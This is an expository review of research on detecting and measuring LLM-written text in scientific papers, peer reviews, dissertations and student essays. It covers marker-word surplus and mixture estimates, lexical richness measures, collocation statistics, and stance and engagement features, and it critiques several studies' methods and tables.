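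The formula for P(x) treats adjectives as independent of one another, which they aren't. To see how much such simplifications mattered, the researchers mixed human and machine reviews in known proportions, from 0% to 25% machine. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for two conferences and within 2.4 for a third. Of the detectors they tried that classify texts one at a time, the best was off by up to 6.2 points on reviews from the conference that supplied the training data and up to 11.2 on others.

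| Conference | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% |

Reviews for Nature portfolio journals showed no significant rise. The percentages are shares of sentences, so 10.6% could mean that about a tenth of reviewers had ChatGPT write their entire reviews or that many reviewers used it for a few sentences each.

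Liang and colleagues also tested which uses of LLMs the method detects. When ChatGPT corrected only typos and grammar in human reviews, the estimate barely rose. When an LLM expanded a reviewer's outline into a full review, the method counted the result as machine text. The boundary is less clear in practice, because an LLM asked for light editing can make larger changes than requested. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques, 2026) found that LLMs significantly changed the meaning of essays even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections.

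Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, extended the method to 1,121,912 preprints and published papers from January 2020 to September 2024. In tests on known mixtures, the error stayed below 3.5 percentage points. By September 2024, the estimate was 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts and 7.7% in mathematics abstracts. For November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the method gave estimates of 2.4% to 3.4% in the four fields with published baselines, although the true share was presumably near zero. The confidence interval for computer science (21.7% to 23.3%) covers only chance variation in the sample, so it is narrower than these errors.

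The weakest part of the method is the machine sample. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 that estimated 18% and 35%, and they attribute the difference to the choice of prompts and models. The jump in *underscore* between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini shows how much the choice of model can matter. If a collection had 40 occurrences of the word per million words, the GPT-4o mini rate would give an α of about 2%, while the GPT-3.5 rate would give an impossible 320%. Using many words instead of one reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

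Liang and colleagues found that a version fitted only to GPT-3.5 text also worked on GPT-4 text, but this doesn't show that it would work on later models. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 2.1 million preprints, also took its word rates for machine-written text from GPT-3.5 rewrites of older abstracts.

### Why estimates for the same year differ

The published estimates for 2024 range from under 10% to over 50%.

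| Texts | Method | Estimate for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | Surplus | At least 13.5% of abstracts |
| PubMed Central abstracts | Corrected surplus | 31% of abstracts |
| PubMed Central papers | Corrected surplus | 52% of papers |
| Articles from four publishers | Overlap of marker rates | 36% of articles |
| Computer science abstracts (September) | Mixture | 22.5% of sentences |
| Nature portfolio abstracts (September) | Mixture | 8.9% of sentences |

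The six estimates in the table do not all measure the same quantity, which explains much of their disagreement. A full paper has many more places where an LLM could leave a marker word than an abstract does, and one altered sentence can be enough for a paper to count. The mixture estimates count sentences instead, and are designed to exclude light proofreading.

*The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (Siler, 2026) analysed the full texts of 7.3 million articles from Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS. Siler identified 228 words whose use had risen sharply after 2022 and scored each article by how often they appeared in it. The estimated share of articles with LLM influence rose from 12% in 2023 to 57% in 2025. It was higher at lower-ranked institutions than at elite universities, and at young for-profit publishers than at their competitors.

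Holzwarth and colleagues argue that Siler's figures are too low. Siler's method compares the distribution of marker-word rates before and after 2022 and treats the part of the new distribution that overlaps with the old one as human. An LLM-assisted article with few marker words falls in the overlap, so it isn't counted as LLM-assisted. This criticism seems right, although Holzwarth and colleagues' own higher figure has the problem with extrapolation described above.

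A neural detector, Pangram, gives a much lower figure for PhD dissertations. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, ran it on the dissertations of nearly all US science and engineering PhD graduates from 2019 to 2026. They found AI writing in 29% of dissertations from 2026, fewer than 5% of which disclosed any AI use. They found none in dissertations from before 2023, which is good evidence that the detector rarely flags human writing in dissertations. The rate was higher among students from non-English-speaking countries, but false positives are a less likely explanation because the unflagged dissertations from before 2023 included work by such students.

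The 29% is compatible with the 89% for biomedical papers because the two figures cover different writers, and a detector might miss a dissertation with only a few polished sentences. Classifying individual dissertations also let Gross and colleagues link them to careers, which they couldn't have done with a single estimate of α for the whole collection. Within the same program and year, graduates whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research.

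### Comparing published changes with known LLM edits

The surplus method assumes that LLMs caused the rise in marker words. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (May 2026) checks this assumption for papers on natural language processing. It compares 20,259 papers from 2020–2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, using ten prompts based on what colleagues and students said they used. If LLM editing caused a change in the published papers, the edited passages should show the same change from the originals.

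Most of the changes in style passed this test. Later papers used more formal words, such as *utilize*, *comprehensive* and *subsequently*, and used *use*, *good* and *then* less. They also used *prompt* more and *embedding* less, but almost all the words that changed strongly in both comparisons were general vocabulary, so the technical terms probably changed because the field's topics did, not because of LLM editing. Both the later papers and the edited passages also had longer words, more adverbial clauses and fewer brackets.

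Stopwords, very common words such as *the* and *of*, were more frequent in the later papers but less frequent in the edited passages. This mismatch is serious because stopword use best distinguished later papers from earlier ones. Words associated with trust, such as *confirm* and *support*, became rarer in published papers, but GPT-3.5's edits didn't show the same decline. The cause might be newer models that edit differently or a change in how people in the field write, so a researcher who treated every change since 2022 as a mark of LLMs could be wrong about some of them.

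The features explained about 29% of the variation between original and edited passages, but only 5.6% between earlier and later papers. Some drop is unavoidable, because LLMs edited only some of the passages in the later papers.

### Deleted words, new models and borrowed vocabulary

Writers who know the marker words can delete them. Mak and Walasek (2025), in *Style, sentiment, and quality of undergraduate writing in the AI era*, tracked eight words associated with ChatGPT in 4,820 reports by psychology students in the UK. Their use rose sharply in 2023 and 2024, then fell in 2025. The students might have used LLMs less that year, but it seems more likely that they had learned to remove the words or that their models produced fewer of them. GPT-5 can't be the reason, because it came out in August 2025, after the students had submitted their reports between May and July. A surplus calculated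 from these eight words would have shown LLM use falling.

Deletion doesn't invalidate a lower bound, since it only makes the bound lower. It is a bigger problem for the mixture method, which assumes that authors don't edit machine text. If authors in the opening example deleted the word from half of the machine abstracts that contained it, the word would appear in 1.4% of all abstracts, and the estimate of α would fall from 0.20 to about 0.09. Using a large group of words reduces the problem somewhat, because few authors who know to remove *delve* would think of removing a word like *these*.

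New models make any fixed word list or sample of machine text less reliable. With the surplus method, researchers can look for new marker words in each year's publications without knowing which models authors used, whereas a mixture study would need fresh text from the new models, generated with realistic prompts. For 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues reused the 379 style words from 2024, so their list is missing any word that became a marker only in 2025. Nearly all of the 379 words were still above their earlier levels in 2025 abstracts.

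People may also have started to use the words without an LLM, which is harder to rule out. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and Brinkmann (2024) found signs of this in speech, and the surplus method would count such borrowing as LLM use. Kobak and colleagues reply that borrowing is probably much smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing, but their data can't test this hypothesis. People who avoid the words because they are associated with LLMs would lower the estimate.

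Holzwarth and colleagues see support for their estimates in surveys, including one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents used LLMs for help with writing. But the surveys match the estimates only loosely. In the surveys they list from the first half of 2024, the share of respondents who used LLMs for particular writing tasks ranged from 8% to 40%, while they estimated 52% for papers that year. People may underreport their use, and the surveys asked different questions of different groups.

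Repeated use of marker words within a paper is better evidence against borrowing. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha, 2025) tracked 12 terms and found that the share of PubMed Central papers using *underscore* at least six times rose more than a hundredfold from 2022 to 2025. Nearly half of the 2024 papers that used any of the terms also used *underscore*, compared with 3% to 14% in 2022. Someone who had picked up the word from reading might use it once or twice, but using it six times, alongside other markers, looks much more like LLM output. This argument is much weaker for papers with only one or two marker words, which the 89% estimate also includes.

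## Vocabulary richness within a text and across texts

Lists of marker words go out of date, so a measure that doesn't depend on particular words would be useful. Lexical richness, or how varied a vocabulary is, is one such measure, but the findings on it conflict. Terčon and Dobrovoljc found that nearly all earlier studies reported a less varied vocabulary in machine text than in human text, while several later studies found the opposite. Much of the conflict comes from how much text each study measured at a time.

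### Why long texts look poorer

The simplest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of types divided by the number of tokens. Covington Innovations, Michael Covington's website, gives the example "A rose is a rose", which has five tokens, three types and a ratio of 0.6. The same page calls the ratio "a badly conceived statistic" because it depends on text length. Writers keep reusing words like *the* and the main words of their topic, so new types appear less often as a text gets longer. If the first 1,000 words of an essay contain 400 types and the next 1,000 add only 200, the ratio falls from 0.40 to 0.30, although the author's style hasn't changed.

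The number of different words and the type-token ratio can rank the same writers in opposite orders. In *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a study of Hindi text, most LLMs used more different words than the human authors but had lower type-token ratios. This happens when the machine texts are longer, and neither count shows whose vocabulary was richer.

### Measures that allow for length

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) solves the problem of text length by using windows of fixed size. With a 50-word window, a program calculates the ratio for words 1 to 50, then 2 to 51, and so on to the end, and averages the results. Covington (2007), in *MATTR User Manual*, describes the measure as independent of text length. Several recent studies recommend MATTR as the only measure with this property, although *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* (2025)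 points out that another has existed since the 1960s.

MATTR gives less weight to words near the beginning and end of a text, since they fall into fewer windows. It also misses repetitions that are farther apart than the length of the window. For example, a text that repeats the same 60 different words in the same order would get a perfect score of 1 with a 50-word window.

MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, is the average number of words a text runs before its type-token ratio falls below a threshold, usually 0.72. Each time this happens, the program counts one segment and starts again from the next word. It then divides the text's length by the number of segments, repeats the process backwards and averages the two results. A 400-word text with five segments in each direction scores 80.

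Researchers also count the words that occur only once. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) divides this count by the number of types. The resulting share changes with sample length, so it is only comparable between samples of similar size. In a large corpus, the words that occur once include names and misspellings as well as rare vocabulary.

### Single texts that were richer than human ones

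Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared 240 human essays with 120 by ChatGPT, 30 from each of four versions. All the essays answered a question from the TOEFL, an English test, about whether broad knowledge is better than specialisation. The human writers came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Half were native English speakers and half were L2 writers, with 30 people from each group at each of four education levels, from high school to doctorate.

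The average MATTR was 42.99 for the machine essays and 38.49 for the human ones. A ratio can't exceed 1, so these figures must be the number of types per 50-word window, which gives ratios of about 0.86 and 0.77. The types are lemmas, so *write* and *wrote* count as one.

| Writers | Average length in words | Types per 50 words | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight human groups | 266–287 | 38.3–38.7 | 1.6–2.1 |
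| GPT-3.5 | 468 | 41.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 | 543 | 41.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 350 | 44.2 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 501 | 45.0 | 0.6 |

The machine essays averaged 249 types in 466 words (0.54), compared with 131 types in 273 words (0.48) for the human essays. Length can't explain the difference, because the machine essays were longer and still had more types per word.

The choice of human writers might partly explain this result. Surprisingly, neither education nor first language made a significant difference to the richness of the human essays. Kendro and colleagues suggest that the question gave people little chance to show a wide vocabulary, and that participants may have hurried because they received a flat fee. More careful or experienced writers might have scored higher. *GenTREC* (2025) compared LLM-generated documents with human documents from an established collection, mostly news, and found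 that the human documents were richer on every measure, including MTLD.

Newer models also score highly. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) gave 18 models everyday writing tasks in four genres, and every model had a higher MTLD than the human texts in every genre. Email gives the fairest comparison because the texts were similar in length. The models' scores for email ranged from 107 to 150, while emails by employees of the energy company Enron averaged 101.5. The Enron emails are more than 20 years old and answer different requests, so the result is better evidence of the models' consistency than of the size of the gap.

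In Milička and colleagues' continuations, several Anthropic models came close to the human texts in vocabulary richness, measured by MATTR with a 100-word window. Richness also depends on temperature, a setting whose higher values make a model choose less likely words more often. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased richness or left it unchanged for every model except DeepSeek in Czech.

### Eight million words that were poorer

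Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, compared the vocabulary richness of machine and human text using samples of about eight million words each. The machine text came from various models and prompts, and the human text was a random sample. He counted the distinct words in each, and the distinct sequences of two, three and four words.

| Unit counted | Machine types | Human types | Human ÷ machine |
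|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 46,260 | 122,758 | 2.65 |
| Two-word sequences | 1,249,862 | 1,923,405 | 1.54 |
| Three-word sequences | 3,389,498 | 4,645,899 | 1.37 |
| Four-word sequences | 4,647,626 | 5,892,513 | 1.27 |

The human sample had more than two and a half times as many different words as the LLM sample. The ratio shrinks for longer word sequences, partly because few of them recur in anyone's writing. The number of different four-word sequences in the human sample is already 89% of the maximum possible.

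The main weakness of this comparison is that Massaro doesn't match the samples by topic. If the human texts cover more subjects, they will contain more names and technical terms whatever their style. Each misspelling also counts as another type. Massaro found that the two samples still had differently shaped frequency distributions when he left out words and sequences that occurred only once. That makes misspellings an unlikely explanation for the difference in shape, but it doesn't rule out topic.

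### How both results can be true

A collection can have a small vocabulary even if each of its texts has a varied one. For example, ten texts of 200 words with 100 types each all have a type-token ratio of 0.5. If all ten use the same 100 types, the collection has a ratio of 100/2,000, or 0.05. If each text after the first adds 40 new types, the collection has 100 + 9 × 40 = 460 types and a ratio of 0.23. Measuring the texts one at a time would show no difference between the two collections.

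The ranking can even reverse between single texts and the whole collection. Suppose a model writes ten texts of 200 words with 110 types each, but each text after the first adds only ten new types to the collection. Each text is richer than those in the example above (0.55 against 0.50), but the collection has only 200 types and a ratio of 0.10.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, found this kind of reversal in texts matched by topic. They had Llama 3 8B rewrite eight collections of documents, from forum answers to scientific papers, without changing the meaning. A ninth dataset, HC3, contains human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. They report that individual machine documents had a higher average type-token ratio than human ones in all nine datasets. Llama shortened the documents in some collections, which alone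 would raise the ratio, but in ANTIQUE, a collection of forum answers, its versions were slightly longer than the originals.

Huang and colleagues used Zipf's law to measure vocabulary across whole collections of texts. Under this law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank^α, where rank is the word's position in a list ordered from the most common word to the rarest. A larger α means that frequency falls faster down the list. They estimated α separately for the 2,000 most common words and for all the rarer ones.

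For the rarer words, α was higher in the machine text in all nine datasets. In ANTIQUE, it rose from 1.65 to 1.85. A word with twice the rank of another was therefore 32% as frequent in the human text and 28% as frequent in the machine text, so the machine text used rare words less. For the common words, α was lower in eight of the nine datasets, so the models used everyday vocabulary more evenly. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern for rare words in the three collections on which the researchers tested them. Differences in topic can't explain these results, because the rewritten texts kept their topics. The results may understate the gap, since a model that rewrites a human text can reuse its rare words.

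*How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023), which introduced the HC3 dataset, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, that people use a more diverse vocabulary. It pooled one human and one ChatGPT answer per question. The human answers contained 79,157 types and ChatGPT's 66,622, although ChatGPT wrote 39% more words. This supports the conclusion for the pooled answers, but doesn't show that a typical human answer is more varied than a typical ChatGPT answer.

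Massaro compared *The Inner Life of an AI*, a 2022 "memoir" that Forrest Xiao prompted ChatGPT to write, with an excerpt of the same length from *The Education of Henry Adams*. In about 31,000 words, ChatGPT used 2,316 types and Adams used 4,666. Adams is a demanding standard, and the memoir was assembled from many prompts, which makes it more like a collection of short texts than a single long one. But the result suggests that a model can avoid repetition within a paragraph and still reuse the same words throughout a book.

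Some of the narrowness in LLM vocabulary is specific to individual models. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that human journalists used about twice as many dictionary entries as any one base model, but a sample drawn from all the models was more diverse than the human text. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) found less variety in newer instruction-tuned models than in these older base models, although it counted detailed grammatical classes of words rather than the words themselves.

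Repeating a request shows directly how little a model's answers can vary. Roongta and colleagues sampled each of 18 models up to ten times per task and published a score for how often its answers began with the same five words. When the scores are converted back to percentages, an average of 92% of Mistral Large's answers to a task shared the same opening, compared with 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the least repetitive model. Mistral Large's MTLD, a measure of richness within a text, was about average for the group and so did not reveal this repetition.

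The vocabulary of scientific texts has grown faster since 2023 than the earlier trend predicted, according to *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026). This may be because researchers who use LLMs still choose their own subjects and supply the technical terms. The findings above therefore don't mean that LLM use has already narrowed the vocabulary of published writing.

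### What richness shows about a single text

A detector that receives one essay can only measure the variety within it. Kendro and colleagues' classifier did this with four measures of richness that don't depend on text length. It labelled 70 of 72 test essays correctly, mistaking one human essay for AI and one AI essay for human. But every essay answered the same question, and the human writers were all paid participants. A detector that learned from these essays to treat rich vocabulary as a sign of AI might wrongly flag journalists' writing. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) found that richness was the dominant group of features only for some combinations of genre and model.

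A cutoff that works for one model can also fail for another. No human essay in Kendro and colleagues' study had more than 43.53 types per 50 words. If each model's scores follow a bell curve, flagging every essay above that value would catch about 99% of o4-mini's essays and 79% of GPT-4.5's, but almost none of GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's.

A difference in spread can help to tell human and machine texts apart even if their average richness is the same. Suppose both average 40 types per 50 words, with a standard deviation of 1.8 for people and 0.6 for a model, roughly the spreads in Kendro and colleagues' data. A score of exactly 40 is then three times as likely from the model as from a person, which is the strongest evidence for the model that any score can provide. A score of 42 is nearly 50 times as likely from a person. The best rule would flag scores between about 39.1 and 40.9, which would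 catch 88% of the machine essays but also flag 40% of the human ones. The difference in spread is therefore much more useful for ruling out machine authorship than for establishing it.

Even this use requires knowing which model to suspect. The small spreads in the table come from 30 answers by one model to one question. When all four versions of ChatGPT are combined, the standard deviation is 1.75, close to the 1.89 for people. More varied prompts would probably widen it.

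With many texts, a detector can directly measure how much they vary. Nieth and colleagues compared 67 linguistic features and found that models varied less than people in four of five registers, but more in conversation. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also found that human texts varied more and resembled one another less than model outputs did. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared writing from successive years and found that 70–80% of the features measured fluctuated more in human authors. Variation in word diversity was among the five most useful signals for distinguishing human from model writing, but a detector would need several years of a person's writing to use it.

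## Collocations and recurrent phrases

Counts of single words ignore which words stand next to each other. Two writers might use *crucial* equally often, but one might follow it with *role* far more often. Such habits could distinguish machine text from human text even when the vocabulary is the same. But researchers have studied these habits much less than single words. The most detailed comparison of word pairs has errors in its tables that undermine its main claims.

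A collocation is a pair of words that occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. Frequency alone doesn't make a pair a collocation, since a pair such as *of the* is frequent largely because both words are common. An idiom is an expression whose meaning a reader can't work out from its words, such as *kick the bucket*, and it may be very rare. A lexical bundle is a sequence of three or more words that recurs across many texts, such as *it is important*. *Comparative Analysis of Lexical Bundles in Academic Writings* (2025) cites the definition by Biber and colleagues, under which bundles are "recurrent expressions, regardless of their idiomaticity, and regardless of their structural status". An incomplete phrase such as *the role of* therefore counts as a bundle if it is common enough.

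### Four measures of association

Suppose *crucial* occurs 200 times in a million words of text, *role* 500 times and *crucial role* 50 times. If the two words were independent, we would expect *role* to follow *crucial* about 200 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.1 times. In general, the expected count E is f1 × f2 / N, where f1 and f2 are the frequencies of the two words and N is the size of the corpus. The observed count O is 50, which is 500 times the expected count.

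The table compares this pair with two others from the same invented corpus. *Of* occurs 30,000 times, *the* 60,000 times and *of the* 8,000 times. In the last column, a first name and a surname occur once each, side by side.

| Measure | Formula | *crucial role* | *of the* | Name used once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | log2(O/E) | 8.97 | 2.15 | 19.93 |
| t-score | (O − E)/√O | 7.06 | 69.3 | 1.00 |
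| logDice | 14 + log2[2O/(f1 + f2)] | 11.19 | 11.51 | 14 |
| ΔP, first word to second | O/f1 − (f2 − O)/(N − f1) | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| ΔP, second word to first | O/f2 − (f1 − O)/(N − f2) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Mutual information (MI) is the ratio of the observed count to the expected count, on the same logarithmic scale as the log ratio for keyness. It favours rare words. The name has by far the highest MI in the table, based on a single occurrence. To avoid such results, researchers usually ignore pairs below some minimum frequency.

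The t-score divides the surplus, O − E, by roughly the amount a count of that size varies by chance. It favours frequent pairs, so *of the* scores far higher than *crucial role*. It also grows with the corpus. Doubling the amount of text, with more of the same kind, would leave the MI of *crucial role* unchanged but multiply its t-score by 1.4.

logDice measures how exclusive a pair is. Its maximum is 14, for two words that never occur apart. Corpus size doesn't appear in the formula, which makes scores from different corpora easier to compare. But *of the* scores about the same as *crucial role*, because each pair accounts for a similar share of its words' occurrences. A high logDice therefore doesn't make a pair distinctive of anyone's style.

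Unlike the other three measures, ΔP depends on which word is used to predict the other. *Role* follows a quarter of the occurrences of *crucial* but only a tiny fraction of other words, so ΔP from *crucial* to *role* is about 0.25. In the other direction it is only 0.10, because *crucial* comes before just one in ten occurrences of *role*. Language models predict each word from the words before it, so machine text might have unusually high values of ΔP from first word to second, but this is a guess because hardly anyone has measured it.

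### Word pairs in student and ChatGPT essays

In *More human than human?*, Zhang and Crosthwaite (2025) compared 30 essays by L2 writers with 30 by ChatGPT-3.5. The L2 writers were undergraduates with upper-intermediate to advanced English at an Australian university. Each student essay had a different topic, chosen by its writer, and ChatGPT was asked to write a 1,000-word academic text on each of these topics. The students' essays averaged 1,170 words and ChatGPT's 896.

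The researchers removed function words such as *the* and *of*, then listed the 20 most frequent word pairs in each set.

| Writer | Pair | Count | Lambda | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | mental health | 57 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| ChatGPT | renewable energy | 39 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| ChatGPT | emotional intelligence | 36 | 7.5 | 19.1 |
| ChatGPT | crucial role | 19 | 5.9 | 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | fast fashion | 19 | 11.2 | 7.6 |
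| ChatGPT | essay explores | 18 | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| ChatGPT | employee motivation | 15 | 7.6 | 15.0 |
| Students | transformational leaders | 15 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Students | transformational leadership | 11 | 6.0 | 11.9 |
| Students | artificial intelligence | 8 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Students | mental health | 7 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Students | team members | 5 | 10.7 | 6.3 |

To calculate lambda, the software counts how often the pair occurs (a), how often the first word has a different word after it (b), how often the second word has a different word before it (c), and how many other pairs there are (d). It adds 0.5 to each count and calculates lambda as ln(ad/bc), a log odds ratio like the one for keyness. Dividing lambda by its standard error, √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), gives z. Lambda measures how strong the association is, while z measures how good the evidence for it is. *Team members* occurs only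 five times in the students' list but has the highest lambda there, because the two words hardly ever occurred apart.

Zhang and Crosthwaite conclude that ChatGPT uses a wider variety of collocations than the students, who rely on a few familiar ones, and that the words in its collocations are more strongly associated. In their view, the students' pairs reflect personal interests such as leadership and careers, while ChatGPT's are more technical and forward-looking.

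Most of these pairs, however, reflect the essay topics rather than the writer's style. Of ChatGPT's 20 pairs, 16 repeat words from the titles the students had chosen, such as *vaccine hesitancy*, *electric vehicles* and *fiscal austerity*. *Public health* and *climate change* aren't in the titles but are also topical. Only *crucial role* and *essay explores* seem to reflect style.

The published tables are also inconsistent with one another. In the table of word frequencies, *art* occurs 83 times in the student essays and *therapy* 90 times, and one student argued for wider use of art therapy. But *art therapy* isn't among the students' top 20 pairs, which include *team members* with only five occurrences. *Emotional intelligence* is missing too, though each of its words occurs more than 80 times.

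The likely reason, judging by the lambda and z values, is that the students' list covers only part of their essays. For *artificial intelligence*, these values fit the count of eight only if *intelligence* was the second word of at most 12 pairs, but the word occurs 90 times in the frequency table. The same calculation gives about 5,700 word pairs in total for the students and 14,000 for ChatGPT, although the students wrote more (about 35,100 words, against 26,900). The keyword table seems to have the same fault. Its log odds ratio makes *sleep* about 4.7 times as common in ChatGPT's essays, but the frequency tables put the word at about 4 per 1,000 words in both sets.

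If so, the two lists are not comparable. Zhang and Crosthwaite point out that ChatGPT's twentieth pair occurs as often as the students' first, but a list drawn from fewer essays will have lower counts. The number of essays also affects lambda, the measure of association strength. Lambda averages 8.9 for ChatGPT's pairs and 7.3 for the students', but having 2.5 times as many remaining pairs (d) would by itself add 0.9.

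The tables also don't support some of the article's written conclusions. The article gives 10.65 as ChatGPT's highest lambda, but that is the value for the students' *team members*, and *fast fashion* has 11.22. It discusses *sustainable development* as a ChatGPT collocation, though the pair isn't in the list. It also describes ChatGPT's collocations as longer than the students', but the researchers counted only pairs.

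In 30 ChatGPT essays on 30 topics, *crucial role* occurred 19 times and *essay explores* 18 times, so these are probably habits of the model under this prompt. *Crucial* also appears in lists of words that later open models overuse. The method starts by removing function words, which excludes pairs such as *role in*, so it could have missed other habits of this kind.

In a second comparison with similar human writers, *Corpus-Based Comparison of ChatGPT and Student Writing on Speaking Prompts*, Nguyen gave ChatGPT and Vietnamese students ten short writing tasks and found more natural collocations in ChatGPT's answers. Research on learner English has found that L2 writers' essays tend to get better marks when their word pairs have a higher average MI, so a difference between ChatGPT and learners may reflect proficiency more than machine authorship. Comparing ChatGPT with skilled first-language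 writers would help to separate the two, but very few studies do this with association measures. There is currently no good evidence that LLMs' word pairs are more or less strongly associated than those of such writers.

### Three-word bundles in native speakers' essays

The evidence on first-language writers is better for longer phrases. *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy* (Hyland, 2026) summarises five studies by Jiang and Hyland that all use the same two sets of 145 argumentative essays. The human set contains 78,060 words by British students and comes from LOCNESS, a corpus of essays by native English speakers. ChatGPT, using GPT-4, wrote the other set, which contains 72,819 words on the same topics, including boxing, transport, the lottery and Britain's relationship with the EU.

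Jiang and Hyland (2024), in *Does ChatGPT argue like students?*, found fewer three-word bundles in ChatGPT's essays than in students', but a higher ratio of different bundles to total occurrences. They interpret the higher ratio as a sign that ChatGPT's bundles are more rigid and formulaic, though it would normally suggest the opposite. If students used 20 different bundles 200 times in all (a ratio of 0.10) and ChatGPT used 20 different bundles 100 times (0.20), students would use each bundle ten times on average and ChatGPT five.

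"Rigid" better describes the types of bundle that ChatGPT preferred. It relied on sequences built from nouns and prepositions, such as *the role of* and *the advantage of*, whereas the students more often used bundles containing clauses. Hyland gives *it is important to note* as an example of the students' type. On this evidence, finding that phrase in an essay is no reason to suspect GPT-4.

Hyland also reports that ChatGPT often announced the stages of its essays with phrases like *this essay will*. This is consistent with the frequent use of *essay explores* in the GPT-3.5 essays, although the human writers, topics and prompts were different. Students also learn to open essays this way, so such a phrase would be weak evidence that a particular student used an LLM.

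Another limitation is the age of the human essays. Some of them describe the Channel Tunnel, which opened in 1994, as unfinished. The students were therefore writing roughly 30 years before GPT-4, and some differences may reflect changes in school and university writing.

The exact prompt is also uncertain, because three of the papers quote different versions of it. ChatGPT is told to write as "an expert in academic writing", as someone "competent in academic writing" or as a competent university student. All three papers give exactly the same word count for the essays, so they presumably describe the same texts. The quoted prompts also ask for 16 essays at once, although Hyland states that ChatGPT generated each one independently. The differences in wording matter because an instruction to write like an academic expert could itself make the essays more impersonal.

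### Opinions, questions and asides

Jiang and Hyland used the same essays to study stance (how writers show their certainty, attitudes and presence) and engagement (how they address their readers). For stance, Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, searched for 140 words and phrases and checked every match by hand. Both researchers coded the same 10% sample and agreed on 96% of cases. Jiang and Hyland (2025), in *Does ChatGPT write like a student?*, did the same for engagement, using about 100 items.

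| Feature | Examples | ChatGPT, per 1,000 words | Students, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | *could*, *perhaps* | 7.46 | 21.25 |
| Boosters | *must*, *certainly* | 3.05 | 9.88 |
| Attitude markers | *unfortunately*, *essential* | 1.68 | 3.22 |
| Self-mention | *I*, *me* | 0.08 | 3.20 |
| Reader mentions | *you*, *we* including the reader | 2.20 | 6.39 |
| Directives | *we need to*, *let us consider* | 1.84 | 6.12 |
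| Appeals to shared knowledge | *of course*, *traditionally* | 1.28 | 1.59 |
| Questions | *But are we right to blame him?* | 0.08 | 1.72 |
| Personal asides | *(hopefully in the near future)* | 0.00 | 1.17 |

The first four rows total 12.26 stance markers per 1,000 words for ChatGPT and 37.55 for the students. The other five rows total 5.40 engagement markers per 1,000 words for ChatGPT and 16.99 for the students. The students' texts contain 134 questions and 91 personal asides, while ChatGPT's contain six questions and no personal asides.

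The word *would* accounts for more than half of the difference in the rate of hedges. The students used it as a hedge 599 times and ChatGPT 18 times. The date of the essays may partly explain this. One student, for instance, asks what would happen if Britain were to join the European single market, a question that was no longer open when GPT-4 wrote about the EU. Without *would*, the students still hedge nearly twice as often as ChatGPT, at 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 7.2.

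Some individual words go against the general pattern. ChatGPT used *often* 125 times and *essential* 39 times, while the students used them 49 times and 5 times. *Must* was about equally common in the two sets (83 and 84). A detector that added all these markers together would lose some of this information.

The overall table in the engagement study lists 499 reader mentions for the students, but a more detailed table lists 721 for *we*, *our* and *us* and 78 for *you* and *your*, a total of 799. The higher figure would raise the students' engagement total from 16.99 to 20.8 per 1,000 words. This would increase the difference from ChatGPT, so the mistake doesn't change the direction of the result.

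Jiang and Hyland also measured how evenly each feature was spread over the essays, on a scale where 0 is perfectly even and values near 1 mean that a few essays contain most of the cases. The students' asides scored 0.72 and their questions 0.48. Many students probably used no asides, so a lack of asides is weak evidence of a machine author. The presence of a question is better evidence of a human author, since at most six of ChatGPT's 145 essays can have contained any. The scores may not be reliable, because the same table gives 0.30 for ChatGPT's asides, although its essays contained none.

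Comparison with published research articles makes these features look even less suitable for detecting machine text. Stance markers were more frequent in the students' essays than in research articles, and less frequent in ChatGPT's. Jiang and Hyland suggest that inexperienced writers may overload their essays with such markers. Engagement markers were more frequent in both sets of essays than in research articles, so a student who writes like a journal author could use even fewer of them than ChatGPT. A detector that treated a low rate as a sign of machine authorship would flag that student.

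Jiang and Hyland attribute ChatGPT's impersonal style to its training data and to how it predicts words from statistical patterns. The studies can't test this explanation, because they compare one model under one kind of prompt. If the request for academic writing caused part of the effect, a user could remove that part by asking for questions and first-person opinions.

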